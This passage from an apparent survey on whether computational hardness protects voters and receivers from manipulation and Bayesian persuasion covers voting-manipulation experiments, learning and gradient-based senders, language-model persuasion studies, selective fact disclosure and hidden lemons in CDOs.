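|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,250 | 59 | 13 |
| 32 | 5 million | 570 | 55 |
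| 64 | 3 × 10¹³ | 14,676 | 963 |
| 128 | 7 × 10²⁶ | 8.4 million | 159,221 |

Walsh's method took about three minutes on average for the largest elections, compared with nearly two hours for the earlier method. The number of steps still grows exponentially, by about 8 percent per additional candidate between 64 and 128 candidates. If that continued, 256 candidates would take about 4 billion steps. When Walsh fixed the number of voters and added only candidates, the growth was 0.8 percent per candidate. Real elections have few candidates, so exponential growth at these rates is no obstacle.

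The search became harder with many voters and many candidates. But in those elections a single voter had very little chance of changing the result, so there was little manipulation to prevent.

Walsh got similar results for correlated votes and for votes sampled from real records. The records included rankings of 32 trajectories for a NASA spacecraft by ten teams of scientists, and votes from a university hiring committee. Because these sources are small, Walsh simulated larger elections by drawing repeatedly from the same ten rankings and duplicating candidates. The real data therefore support his conclusion less strongly than the number of simulated elections suggests.

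Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, studied a simpler rule, under which each voter vetoes one candidate and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. With three candidates and weighted votes, a coalition's manipulation problem is equivalent to PARTITION. Walsh tested 10,000 elections for each data point. When votes were independent and random, he solved every election with little search, including those where the coalition was just large enough to have a realistic chance, a case earlier theory had left open. He also gave a rough argument, without claiming a proof, that the share of hard elections roughly halves with each additional coalition member.

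He did find hard elections by constructing ones that were finely balanced. Suppose the coalition wants candidate C to win, the other voters all veto C with a total weight of 100, and the coalition's weights add up to 200. Since ties go to the coalition, C wins only if the coalition puts exactly 100 of veto weight on each of the two rivals. Finding an equal split is hard when the weights have about as many binary digits as the coalition has members. With much smaller weights, there are usually many equal splits, and one is easy to find.

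Adding one voter with a weight of 10 can make the problem easy. If this voter vetoes a rival, the coalition needs only 90 against that rival and has 10 to spare, so it no longer needs an exact split. If the voter vetoes C, the coalition needs 110 against each rival, or 220 in total, more than it has. In Walsh's experiments, a single random vote of about the same weight as the coalition members' votes was enough to make the problem easy.

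In his 2011 survey, Walsh reports that almost all of the many millions of elections in these experiments were either easy to manipulate or easy to prove safe.

### Replies from complexity theorists

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, defend worst-case results as a necessary first step, because if a fast method solves every instance of a problem, there is no point in asking how often the problem is hard. They also object that studies of how often heuristics succeed depend on particular distributions of votes and sometimes on unproven assumptions. This is a good reason to prove worst-case theorems, but those theorems alone don't establish premise 2.

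Their other objection is that a heuristic can nearly always be right even when the problem isn't easy on average. Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) give an extreme example in *Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas*. The answer to their problem is "no" for every input except some strings made up entirely of zeros, and which of those strings get a "yes" encodes the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. A method that answers "no" whenever the input contains a 1, and "don't know" otherwise, is right on all but one input of each length. But because no algorithm solves the whole problem, none is fast on average in the standard sense, which counts the time spent on every input.

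Procaccia and Rosenschein proposed "junta" distributions, which concentrate on hard inputs, hoping that a problem that is easy under one such distribution would be easy under any reasonable distribution. Erdélyi and colleagues show that the three basic conditions in the definition are too weak for this, because some distribution meets them and still makes SAT, a standard logic problem, look easy.

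These objections matter for what one can conclude about a problem in general, but they matter less for receivers. A sender whose method fails on one input in a billion loses almost nothing, even if the problem has no fast solution on average. Receivers care more about whether the tested inputs resemble the ones that senders face, so the dependence on particular distributions is the more serious objection.

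### From ballots to signaling schemes

A voter trying to manipulate an election gains nothing from a ballot that almost changes the winner. A sender chooses a table of probabilities, and its payoff often varies gradually with the entries, so a scheme that is nearly right usually gets it most of the optimum. In this respect, hardness should protect receivers from persuasion less than it protects elections from manipulation. The exceptions are senders that must pass a threshold, like a candidate who needs a majority.

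The two cases also differ in who sets the rules. In voting, the people who want to prevent manipulation can choose the rule. Conitzer and Sandholm show that manipulating a knockout tournament between candidates is easy if the voters know the schedule, but NP-hard if the organizers draw it at random after the votes are in. Receivers seldom have this power. The sender designs the scheme, and often the setting too, so it can avoid the hard cases.

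Lack of information makes both problems harder. Conitzer and Sandholm prove, under weak assumptions, that if manipulation is hard for weighted coalitions that know the other votes, it is also hard for a single voter who is uncertain about them. Dey (2016), in *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice*, finds that partial knowledge of the votes makes manipulation intractable for many common rules. A sender who doesn't know the receivers' types has a similar problem. But these are also worst-case results, and a platform can collect data on its users more easily than a voter can learn other people's ballots.

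Walsh's extra voter suggests a test for signaling, which is whether hard instances stay hard after small random changes. The hard elections of Castiglioni and colleagues, in which the sender either can win with certainty or can't win at all, even if voters accept losses of up to ε, pass a limited version of this test. Changing every payoff by at most ε/4 shifts any comparison between the two candidates by at most ε/2. A scheme that won before the change is therefore still ε/2-persuasive, and if no scheme could win before, no ε/2-persuasive scheme can win afterward. To find the best ε/2-persuasive scheme, the sender must still solve the logic puzzle encoded in the election. But ε is below 1/12,000 in the proof, so this covers only changes smaller than about 1/48,000 of the payoff range, and real payoffs are much less certain than that.

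Walsh's main experiment would also carry over to persuasion. One could estimate priors and payoffs from real customers or voters, generate signaling problems from them, and measure how close fast methods come to the optimum. Dughmi, Bhaskar and colleagues, and Rubinstein prove theorems but run no such experiments, so their hardness results can't settle premise 2 for the problems that platforms face.

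### What protective hardness would require

A hardness result would have to meet several conditions to protect receivers from a capable sender:

1. It applies to most instances of a distribution that resembles the sender's real problems, at realistic sizes. The planted clique results apply to most instances, but of a distribution that probably resembles few real problems, and only for very large games.
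2. It rules out good approximations, including schemes that exploit the small mistakes receivers make. The voting theorem of Castiglioni and colleagues does this only for mistakes too small for most people to notice.
3. It covers the task of choosing a message for the state that has occurred. Dughmi and Xu's theorem for a single receiver covers only the calculation of the optimal scheme's value.
4. It still holds if the sender uses private messages, hides the names of the options or asks receivers what they want.
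5. When the sender can't find its best scheme, what it does instead is better for receivers. This often fails for a sender whose easy alternative is silence, as with the adviser and the two stocks.

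## How well do learned and heuristic senders do?

Walsh could measure how hard elections are to manipulate in practice because he could generate thousands of them and check every answer. The nearest equivalent for persuasion is a handful of studies of senders that don't solve their problem exactly. These senders may test schemes on receivers and observe the responses, adjust a scheme's probabilities step by step to raise their payoff, or have a language model propose messages and keep the ones that work. If one of them came close to the optimum on large problems from the hard families, that would be strong evidence against premise 2. Testing this requires problems that are large enough to be hard but whose optimum the experimenter knows.

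### Learning from what customers do

A sender often doesn't know its receivers, which is a more basic problem than computation. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* gives the example of a marketplace that knows a product's quality but can't see the reviews its customers read on another site. It sees only whether they buy.

Suppose 30 percent of products are good, and customers buy if the chance that a product is good is at least 50 percent. Without the review site, this is the prosecutor's problem again, and the marketplace can sell 60 percent of the time. Now suppose the site gives positive reviews to 80 percent of good products and 20 percent of bad ones. A customer whose belief that the product is good is 0.2 before reading the review will buy if the review is positive, and a customer at 0.8 will buy even if it is negative. The marketplace's best scheme brings customers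 to 0.2 five times in six and to 0.8 otherwise, and it sells 43 percent of the time. If the marketplace tells customers nothing, it sells 38 percent of the time. If it ignores the site and keeps its old scheme, it sells only 30 percent of the time, because half of the customers it brings to a belief of 0.5 then read a negative review.

Regret measures this kind of shortfall over T rounds, as what the best scheme would have earned minus what the learner earned. The marketplace that overlooks the site loses about 0.13 per customer, so its regret grows in proportion to T. A "no-regret" learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per round shrinks to zero.

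The marketplace can work out what the site does from purchases alone. It sends messages that bring customers to a chosen belief, varies that belief from 0 to 1, and records how often they buy good and bad products. Nobody buys when the belief is below 0.2. At 0.2, the purchase rate jumps to 80 percent for good products and 20 percent for bad ones, and at 0.8 it jumps to 100 percent for both. The marketplace can infer how accurate the reviews are from the positions and sizes of these jumps.

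With more states, the outside signals can divide the possible beliefs into exponentially many regions. The learner still needs to search along only one line through them, since each outside signal causes at most one jump on the line. Once it has found the jumps by repeated halving, it computes a scheme with a safety margin and uses that scheme for the remaining rounds. If there are n states, m possible outside signals and a rarest state with probability p, its regret is at most about

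$$\left(\frac{m^3 n^7}{p}\right)^{1/4} T^{3/4},$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how unequal the customer's stakes are across states. Since T to the power 3/4 grows more slowly than T, this is a no-regret learner.

The guarantee is weak at realistic numbers. In the review example, the fraction inside the brackets is about 3,400. After a million customers, the formula guarantees only an average loss below 0.24, which is more than the marketplace loses by ignoring the reviews. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.01 would take about 3 × 10¹¹ customers. A real marketplace would probably do far better, because 10,000 customers are enough to measure one purchase rate to within about a percentage point.

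After learning, the sender must still find a scheme that suits the estimated outside signals, and this last step takes time that grows like 2 to the power nm. That factor is 16 in the review example but about 10¹⁵ with ten states and five grades of review. This 2026 result shows that a sender can get the information it lacks, but how hard the remaining problem is when receivers have two actions is still open.

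### What learning can't get around

For several receivers, there is a definite negative result. *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm that sends private messages to many potential buyers, each of whom either buys or doesn't. An adversary chooses every buyer's type for every round in advance, from a fixed number of types. In each round, the firm picks a scheme, sends its messages and then learns all the types, so it knows exactly how any other scheme would have done.

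Because matching the best scheme may be too much to ask, they measure the firm against a fraction α of it. Let f(φ, k) be the firm's expected payoff from scheme φ when the buyers' types are k. The α-regret is

$$\alpha\,\max_{\varphi}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\varphi,k_t)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\varphi_t,k_t),$$

and a learner succeeds if this grows more slowly than T. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that no learner with polynomial running time per round succeeds for any constant α, however small, when the firm's payoff depends only on the number of buyers. The same holds when each additional buyer is worth more than the last. The result assumes that NP is not contained in RP, the class of problems that a fast randomized method can solve if it is allowed to miss some "yes" answers but never to give a false one. Most researchers believe this.

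The proof starts from an offline version of the problem, in which the firm has a list of possible combinations of types and their probabilities. Getting any constant fraction of the optimum in this version is NP-hard, even for a firm that needs only two buyers. A successful learner would solve the offline problem if it played against a combination drawn at random from the list in each round. After enough rounds, its average payoff would be close to the fraction α of the optimum, so at least one of the schemes it had used would be a good approximation.

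As with a single receiver, the difficulty comes from the hidden types, but here the firm must also coordinate its messages across many combinations of types. More data can't help, since the learner already sees everything after each round.

However, asking buyers their types can help the firm. The menus in *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* remove the offline hardness for these same two kinds of payoff, so the theorem protects only buyers whose types the firm can't learn before writing to them.

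With diminishing returns, learning works. Castiglioni and colleagues give a polynomial-time learner for α = 1 − 1/e, the same share that a firm can guarantee when it knows everyone's type. The learner avoids searching the enormous space of schemes. Instead, it keeps a list of payoffs, one for each combination of types it has seen so far, nudges the entry for the latest combination upward, and then looks for a scheme that can deliver roughly those payoffs. Its α-regret after T rounds is at most

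$$\sqrt{T}\left(1+\frac{E}{2}\right),$$

where E is the number of different combinations it has seen. If buyers come in ten recurring combinations, the average loss after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 20 buyers with two types each have about a million combinations. If all of them occur, the bound says nothing until about 3 × 10¹¹ rounds have passed.

### Gradient search for schemes that people can learn

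All these learners face receivers who know the scheme, but people usually have to learn it from experience, as when city residents find out over the years what an official alert really means. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) models a receiver who counts how often each state has followed each signal, acts on those frequencies, and then sees the true state.

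A sender that has computed its exact optimum does badly against a receiver who learns from experience. An optimal scheme tends to reveal just enough to persuade the receiver, as the prosecutor's test leaves the judge indifferent at 50 percent, so a small error in the receiver's estimate will often lead it to reject the action the sender wants.

Probine and colleagues construct an extreme case. In its four-state version, the states are equally likely, and the receiver bets on a state only if it is the most likely and each of the others has a probability of at least 1/6. The sender gets 1 if the receiver bets on the true state and 0 otherwise. Its optimal scheme has four signals, each of which raises the probability of one state to 1/2 and lowers the other three to exactly 1/6, for a payoff of 0.5. After long experience, the receiver's estimates of those three probabilities are each about as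 likely to fall below 1/6 as above it. By a normal approximation, all three are at least 1/6 only about 8 percent of the time, so the sender gets about 0.04.

A more generous scheme does much better. If each signal raises one state's probability to 0.4 and leaves the others at 0.2, the sender gives up a fifth of its optimal payoff. But a receiver who has seen each signal 500 times bets as intended about nine times in ten, so the sender gets about 0.36.

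Probine and colleagues search for such schemes in two ways. The first, stochastic gradient descent, simulates many receivers with limited experience, estimates how a small change in each entry of the scheme would alter the sender's payoff, and adjusts the entries to increase it. The second replaces the learning receiver with one who chooses at random but favors better actions, and who errs most often when two actions are nearly equally good. This makes the sender's payoff a smooth function of the scheme and requires no simulation. Either method can miss the best scheme because the payoff can have several peaks.

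In the four-state game, the simulated-receiver method did best for receivers with up to about 300 rounds of experience, partly because it settled on fewer signals for them to learn. For receivers with more experience, the random-choice method did well. Both beat the exact optimum for informed receivers, which did badly however much experience the receivers had.

The same thing happened in random games with four states, four actions and payoffs drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Probine and colleagues tested only the random-choice method there, because simulation took too much computation. They averaged over the roughly 60 of 100 games where the search converged at every setting, so the results may overstate the method's performance. Their largest example is a city with 40 locations and 20 possible incidents, where the planner wants residents to stay far from the incident and residents want to be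 near the center. For residents with 100 rounds of experience, the gradient method found a scheme in which the planner's payoff comes from two signals, compared with four in the exact optimum.

These results weaken premise 3, because a sender can do better by missing the exact optimum when receivers learn by experience. Probine and colleagues didn't compute the best scheme for such receivers, so the results don't show how close the gradient methods came to it.

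A sender that insists on a nearly optimal scheme for informed receivers faces a proven limit. To get within 1/n of the optimum in one n-state game, it needs receivers with at least on the order of n⁴ rounds of experience. For 20 states, that is 160,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. In a similar game where a leader commits to a strategy but has no private information, about n³ log n rounds are enough. A faster computer doesn't lower either number, because the limit is on how quickly the receiver learns.

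### Language models as senders

Language models can write the actual letter or slogan instead of choosing from a short list of signals. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses them as both sender and receiver in three textbook games with known solutions: a prosecutor and a judge, police who announce which stretches of road they patrol, and a professor who recommends students. In the professor's game, a third of the students are strong. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor wants every student hired. The professor's best scheme recommends every strong student and half of the weak ones, so two-thirds of the students get jobs.

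The method searches over instructions to the models, such as what tone to take or how much detail to include. The sender and receiver each have a pool of instructions. In every iteration, a language model proposes a new instruction for each side that should do better against the other side's current mixture, and a game solver recomputes the mixtures. The receiver's instructions include the main parts of the sender's, to imitate commitment. A penalty discourages messages that the receiver would do better to disobey.

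Li and colleagues measure the result by exploitability, which is how much the two sides could still gain by switching to their best replies. It fell to about 0.1 after ten iterations, averaged over 20 runs. That is a respectable result, but the remaining gap is not negligible when the sender's optimum is 0.60 in the courtroom and 0.67 in the professor's game. Performance dropped slightly when the models wrote free text instead of messages limited to one of two verdicts.

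The sender was honest about strong students and guilty defendants 100 percent of the time, which is optimal. This is weak evidence of strategic skill, because a model trained to be truthful may do it anyway. When Li and colleagues used a version of Llama without such training, honesty did not always reach 100 percent. Lying about the right share of the weak students is harder.

They also ran a five-round version in which the receiver remembers earlier rounds. The sender's rate of lying rose and fell during training, as the receiver punished excessive lying, and then settled at a fairly low level. Nobody can compute the equilibrium of this game, so there is no benchmark for judging whether that level is good for the sender.

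In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) let the sender choose a framing, such as a slogan, which changes the receiver's prior without conveying anything about the particular state. An ordinary signaling scheme then works on the changed prior. In their case study, an outdoor clothing brand wants to sell to fashion-conscious customers. Its products are chic or functional, and durable or not, which makes four states, and customers can buy at full price, buy on sale or not buy. A language model proposes a slogan and product description, and another call to a model predicts what customers would then believe. A linear program finds the best discount policy for that belief. The first model then receives the sender's payoff, multiplied by a score for how truthful the text is, and proposes new text.

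GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both improved on the starting text, which came from the outdoor brand Patagonia. Claude made bigger changes between attempts and ended with the higher score. For the starting text, GPT-5.2's predicted beliefs were close to those that Dütting and colleagues inferred from 55 people's judgments.

Both models stayed below an upper bound that assumes a slogan can make customers believe anything. Dütting and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of what slogans can achieve, but a poor search over slogans could also produce a gap, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

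Their theorems cover a case that the experiment avoided. When the signaling scheme is fixed, finding even an approximately optimal prior to induce is NP-hard, and a tiny error in predicting beliefs can change the receiver's action. The problem is easier to approximate, though it looks bigger, when the sender chooses both the framing and the scheme. The sender can then adjust the scheme to the prior, so small errors matter little, and a quasi-polynomial method gets close to the optimum with an ε-persuasive scheme.

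With framing, the receiver is also no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as she would with no message. Suppose the prosecutor could raise the judge's prior of guilt to 0.45 when the true share of guilty defendants is 0.3. Without any hard computation, he could then design a test that flags nine in eleven innocent defendants and is still believed. The judge would convict 87 percent of the time and be right in only 43 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent if she had kept her original prior and heard nothing.

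Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, test senders on a larger scale, in a setting that is not a solvable game. They took 475 claims from collections of human debates and had one model argue for each claim to a second model, which reported its stance on a seven-point scale. Against Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, DeepSeek-R1 raised the average stance by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. GPT-4o raised it by 0.06 and 0.62 points. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

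Cheng and You also trained a very small sender, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for moving the receiver. Over three rounds, its gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. Its gain also rose with receivers it hadn't trained against, from 1.34 to 1.67 with Mistral-7B but only from 0.80 to 0.86 with Qwen2.5-7B.

The choice of receiver mattered more than the training. With a single message, the untrained 3B model moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points. The far stronger DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points but Llama-3.1-8B by only 0.23.

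These gains probably don't measure information design at all. A Bayesian receiver's beliefs must average to its prior. If the receiver reports its expected position, rounded to the nearest point on the scale, rounding can shift its starting stance and its average final stance by at most half a point each, so no sender could raise the average stance by more than one point. The gains of 1.27 and 1.48 exceed that limit, so under that assumption the receivers weren't discounting one-sided arguments as a Bayesian would. The senders did well by exploiting this, which didn't require solving the sender's problem.

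### How hard were the test problems?

When there are few states and actions, the number of unknowns in the linear program is a fair measure of how hard a one-receiver problem is.

| Experiment | Unknowns | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, one-round games | 4 | Known optimum | Exploitability about 0.1 after ten iterations |
| Li and colleagues, five rounds | Not a single linear program | None | Lying settles at a fairly low rate |
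| Probine and colleagues, four-state game | 64 | Exact optimum for informed receivers | Both methods beat it when receivers must learn |
| Probine and colleagues, random games | 16 | Exact optimum for informed receivers | Random-choice method beats it, averaged over about 60 of 100 games |
| Probine and colleagues, city alerts | 800 | Exact optimum for informed receivers | Two main signals instead of four |
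| Dütting and colleagues | 12 for each slogan | Starting text, and an upper bound | Above the starting text, below the bound |
| Cheng and You | No formal instance | Receiver's starting stance | Up 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 in three (DeepSeek-R1) |

None of these experiments used an instance from the families that have been proven hard, such as public messages to many voters, planted cliques or long lists of independent options. Where the experimenters knew the optimum, the problem was small enough to solve exactly, so success there shows that a language model or a gradient method can find a scheme that exact methods would also have found. Premise 2 is about problems that exact methods can't handle, and these experiments don't include any.

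A fairer test would be easy to build. In Dughmi's game, an experimenter who plants the cliques knows a scheme that clearly beats silence, however large the network is. The experimenter could give a learned sender only the network and see whether its scheme earns noticeably more than silence. A network of 22,500 nodes, about where Dughmi's proof starts to apply, takes up roughly 32 megabytes. If the planted clique conjecture is true, every fast sender must fail on large enough networks, and the experiment would show at what size the learned sender starts to fail. The same approach works for the hard elections in *Public Bayesian Persuasion* if the experimenter builds them from a logic puzzle with a known solution.

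## Does hardness weigh more on the receiver than on the sender?

Most of the theorems and experiments so far limit the sender's computation. The standard model assumes that the receiver knows the scheme, computes its posterior exactly and always finds its best action. But real receivers usually have less computing power than senders. If the receiver faces the hard problem, hardness can protect the sender instead of the receiver.

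### Choosing which true facts to report

The sender in Wojtowicz's model can't lie but can choose which facts to mention. The model has a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, a claim E that is true in some of them, and a list of facts, each true in some of them. When the sender reports a set of facts R, the receiver rules out every outcome that conflicts with any of them. Its belief in the claim is then

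$$\pi(E \mid R) = \frac{\pi\big(E \cap \bigcap_{F \in R} F\big)}{\pi\big(\bigcap_{F \in R} F\big)},$$

and the question is whether some selection of facts raises this belief to a threshold p. Checking a given selection takes a few comparisons and additions. Finding one may mean searching through all the selections, and 50 facts allow about 10¹⁵ of them. Wojtowicz's theorem is that the problem is NP-complete.

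The proof starts from the exact cover problem, which is to choose groups from a given collection so that every element belongs to exactly one chosen group. For example, if the elements are 1, 2 and 3 and the groups are {1, 2}, {3} and {2, 3}, the first two groups are an exact cover. The proof turns this example into seven equally likely outcomes: 1, 2, 3, their copies 1′, 2′ and 3′, and an extra outcome z. The sender wants the receiver to be certain of the claim, which is true only in z. Each group becomes a fact that is true in z, in the group's elements, and in the copies of the elements outside the group.

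| Groups whose facts the sender reports | Outcomes still possible | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 1, 2, 3′, z | 1/4 |
| {1, 2} and {2, 3} | 2, z | 1/2 |
| {1, 2} and {3} | z | 1 |

Reporting two overlapping groups leaves their shared element possible, and failing to cover an element leaves its copy possible. Only the exact cover seems to leave z as the sole possibility.

This fails with three groups, because an element stays possible only if it belongs to every reported group. If the groups are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, reporting all three facts leaves only z, although no exact cover exists. The sender in this construction never has to search, since it can report everything. Grastien's objection that certainty is an easy threshold applies more generally. For each outcome in which the claim is true, the sender can collect every fact that holds there and check whether those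 facts rule out all the outcomes in which the claim is false.

Hardness returns at lower thresholds, where a fact can hurt the claim as well as help it. Suppose a company's claim could be true in five equally likely ways. It could be false because of any one of three objections, each five times as likely as one of those ways, or for a fourth reason that no fact can rule out, which is as likely as one of those ways. Each of the company's five facts answers some of the objections but also rules out a different one of the five ways. If the company discloses no facts, investors believe the claim with probability 5/21, or 24 percent. Disclosing two facts that answer all three objections raises this to 75 percent. Adding a third fact lowers it to 67 percent, and leaving any objection unanswered keeps it at 40 percent or less. To reach 75 percent, the company has to answer every objection with at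 most two facts. With many facts and objections, this is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

In this example, however, the company can easily come close. Suppose there are 1,000 facts and 100 objections (each now 1,000 times as likely as any one way), and 20 facts can answer them all. The company can reach a belief of 99.90 percent. Repeatedly adding the fact that answers the most remaining objections takes at most 112 facts and still gives 99.89 percent. So NP-hardness at an exact threshold doesn't make the problem hard for a company that would accept a slightly lower belief.

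The receiver in this model takes each fact at face value and never asks why the sender chose it. In the five-fact example, the facts together prove the claim false, yet two of them can make investors 75 percent sure it is true. The guarantee that a receiver does at least as well as if the sender had stayed silent doesn't apply here. Asking for the remaining facts would protect the investors and takes no clever search.

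Wojtowicz concedes that some cases are easy for the sender, such as cherry-picking draws from a normal distribution to support a claim about its mean. Suppose a researcher has 100 draws with a true mean of zero and wants to suggest that the mean is positive. The researcher only needs to sort the draws and try each cutoff. The average of the highest 27 is typically about 6.3 standard errors above zero, which would count as overwhelming evidence in a test that ignores the selection.

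The proof also assumes that the input lists every outcome with its probability, which makes a selection easy to check. But a short description can stand for a list too long to write out. Fifty coin flips have about 10¹⁵ outcomes, and the probability that they satisfy a complicated logical condition depends on how many outcomes satisfy it. Counting them is #P-hard in general. A receiver who is told that certain facts make a claim likely may then be unable to check this, and so have to trust the sender.

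Wojtowicz's two conclusions from the theorem have opposite implications for receivers. If persuasion takes costly skilled labor, receivers face less of it, but if people adopt selections of facts they couldn't have found themselves, senders have more influence over them. Cheaper computing weakens the first effect, since the sender can search more. It weakens the second only if receivers get the same help, for instance from a rival who supplies the opposing facts. Both conclusions rest on worst-case hardness, so they explain the cost of lobbying or litigation only if typical cases are hard too.

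### Hiding bad loans in public view

A sender can also create a problem that only it knows how to solve. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a contract that contains a 1,000-digit number and pays if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the number's factors. The seller made the number by multiplying two others, so it knows the factors and can estimate the contract's value. Buyers can't, because nobody knows a feasible way to factor such a number.

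Arora and colleagues find a similar effect in a real security that banks sell, the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), which is backed by a pool of loans. In their model, a bank sorts its loans into classes, such as loans to borrowers in one state with similar credit scores. All loans in a "lemon" class default, while each loan in any other class defaults with probability 1/2. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only the probability of each possible number of lemons.

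The bank builds many products, each from loans in different classes. In the simplest design, a product pays a fixed sum unless defaults exceed a threshold, say three standard deviations above the average. A pool of 100 loans without lemons has 50 defaults on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the product fails only if more than 65 loans default, which happens about one time in a thousand. With 30 lemons, the pool has 65 defaults on average, and the product fails nearly half the time. In a pool of 10,000 loans, 300 lemons have the same effect, although they are only 3 percent of the pool.

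If the bank spreads its lemons randomly, few products contain enough of them to matter. It does better by concentrating them in some products and charging the normal price for every product. Arora and colleagues call this a booby trap.

Every buyer can see which classes went into which product. A buyer with unlimited computing power could therefore check every group of classes for one that appears too often in some set of products. The buyer wouldn't need to know which classes are lemons, because a random assignment almost never produces such a pattern. But 1,000 classes contain about 10¹⁴⁰ different groups of 100, which is too many to check.

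The trap is a group of products and classes with unusually many links between them, in a network that links each product to its classes. Arora and colleagues assume that, for certain sizes, no polynomial-time method can tell a random network from one with such a group planted in it. This assumption is closely related to the planted clique conjecture and, like it, concerns typical instances. The bank plants the group itself, so only the buyer has to search for it, whereas the hidden cliques in Dughmi's game stop the sender, who has to find them.

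The number of products that the bank can rig without detection is about n√(M/N), ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the number of classes, M the number of products and n the expected number of lemon classes. Each product is worth about N/2M, so the buyers lose about

$$n\sqrt{\frac{M}{N}} \times \frac{N}{2M} = \frac{n}{2}\sqrt{\frac{N}{M}}.$$

Many real CDOs are "tranched", which means that the safer part still pays whatever is left when defaults pass the threshold. The table gives the cost of lemons to buyers as a multiple of n, ignoring constant factors, for pools of 10,000 loans and ten times as many classes as products.

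| What the bank sells | Lemons placed randomly | Undetectable trap |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | 1 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing products | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Tranched products | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The trap makes lemons about 32 times as costly in both all-or-nothing and tranched products. Buyers of all-or-nothing products end up worse off than if they had bought the loans directly, while buyers of tranched products remain much better off.

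Buyers who know about traps will pay less, which hurts honest banks because they have no simple way to prove that their products are clean. In an example from Arora and colleagues, the seller values a dollar of future loan income at 90 cents, and buyers expect a tenth of the classes to be lemons. A seller with that many lemons loses 6.2 percent of the portfolio's nominal value by selling the loans directly and 9 percent by selling nothing. Compared with selling directly, selling many all-or-nothing products reduces the loss to 2.3 percent if buyers can rule out traps, but raises it to about 8.5 percent if they can't. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove that the bank rigged the products even after the losses occur.

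The result drew objections soon after it appeared. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, attributed the hardness to NP-completeness. A commenter, Keith Irwin, replied that people often solve NP-complete problems in practice, that nobody had calculated running times for real products, and that an approximate price might be good enough for buyers. Boaz Barak, one of the researchers, conceded that they had not studied real products closely. But he pointed out that their assumption is about average cases and covers exactly the networks in their model, so Irwin's first objection fails. He added that buyers in practice relied on simulations that would miss a planted group.

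Approximation doesn't clearly help buyers either, because the assumption rules out telling apart two kinds of portfolio whose values differ substantially. A more serious problem for the theory is the number of asset classes it may need. For a result about CDOs built from other CDOs, Arora and colleagues use pools of D = N^0.3 loans, where N is the number of classes, and put 6√D lemons in each rigged pool. A pool can hold that many lemons only if D is at least 36, which requires about 150,000 classes. Real markets probably don't have that many, although the researchers chose these numbers for convenience and others may work.

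Buyers can also change how the products are built. Another commenter suggested letting the buyer choose which loans go together, or using a random number generator that both sides can inspect. The bank could then no longer place its lemons. Arora and colleagues propose more exotic products whose payoffs a few lemons can't shift. The bank would need a much denser trap, which known methods could find. Both remedies require receivers or regulators to control the design, which a receiver who simply gets a message from a platform can't do.

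### Receivers who choose imprecisely or learn the rule

Weak receivers don't always help the sender. In *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024), the receiver may take any action that is less than δ worse than its best one, and the sender plans for whichever of these is worst for the sender. In one example, a seller calls every good apple and 49.9 percent of the bad ones "probably good". A buyer who believes that a third of the apples are good will buy on that message, but one who believes that only 32 percent are good never buys.

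This uncertainty makes the sender leave a margin. Suppose the judge may pick either verdict when their payoffs differ by less than 0.1. The prosecutor then has to make "guilty" results correct 55 percent of the time instead of 50. The conviction rate falls from 60 to about 55 percent, and the share of correct verdicts rises from 70 to about 75 percent. An ε-persuasive scheme instead exploits the judge's tolerance for small losses. Imprecision therefore protects the judge only if the sender can't count on her to go along when the choice is close.

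The margin also complicates the sender's computation, because one message per action no longer suffices. In an example from Yang and Zhang, the sender and receiver both get 1 if the receiver's action matches the state, which is usually 0 or 1. In a rare third state, both actions give them 0. The receiver accepts any expected loss smaller than 1. If it knows for certain that the state is 0, or that it is 1, the wrong action would lose it 1, so it chooses correctly. If it has any doubt, the expected loss is smaller than 1, and it may choose wrongly. With only two messages, the sender has to combine the rare state with one of the others and loses about half its payoff. A third message, announcing the rare state, avoids this loss.

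In general, a message must encode the whole set of actions the receiver might take. An optimal scheme may use up to n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ messages for n actions, or about 10 million for 20 actions. Yang and Zhang prove that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, even with one receiver and every state listed. They also give polynomial-time methods for problems with few states or few actions, and a quasi-polynomial method that gets within any fixed error of the optimum. The receiver's weakness therefore makes the sender's problem harder, but only in the worst case and only when the sender needs a near-exact answer.

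A receiver who has to learn the scheme from experience also pushes the sender toward clearer messages. The experiments by Probine and colleagues found this in small games, and they also prove a bound. After k rounds of experience, a sender whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 falls short of what the scheme would earn from an informed receiver by at most

$$\sum_{s}\sqrt{\frac{p_s}{k}}\;\frac{\nu_s}{d_s},$$

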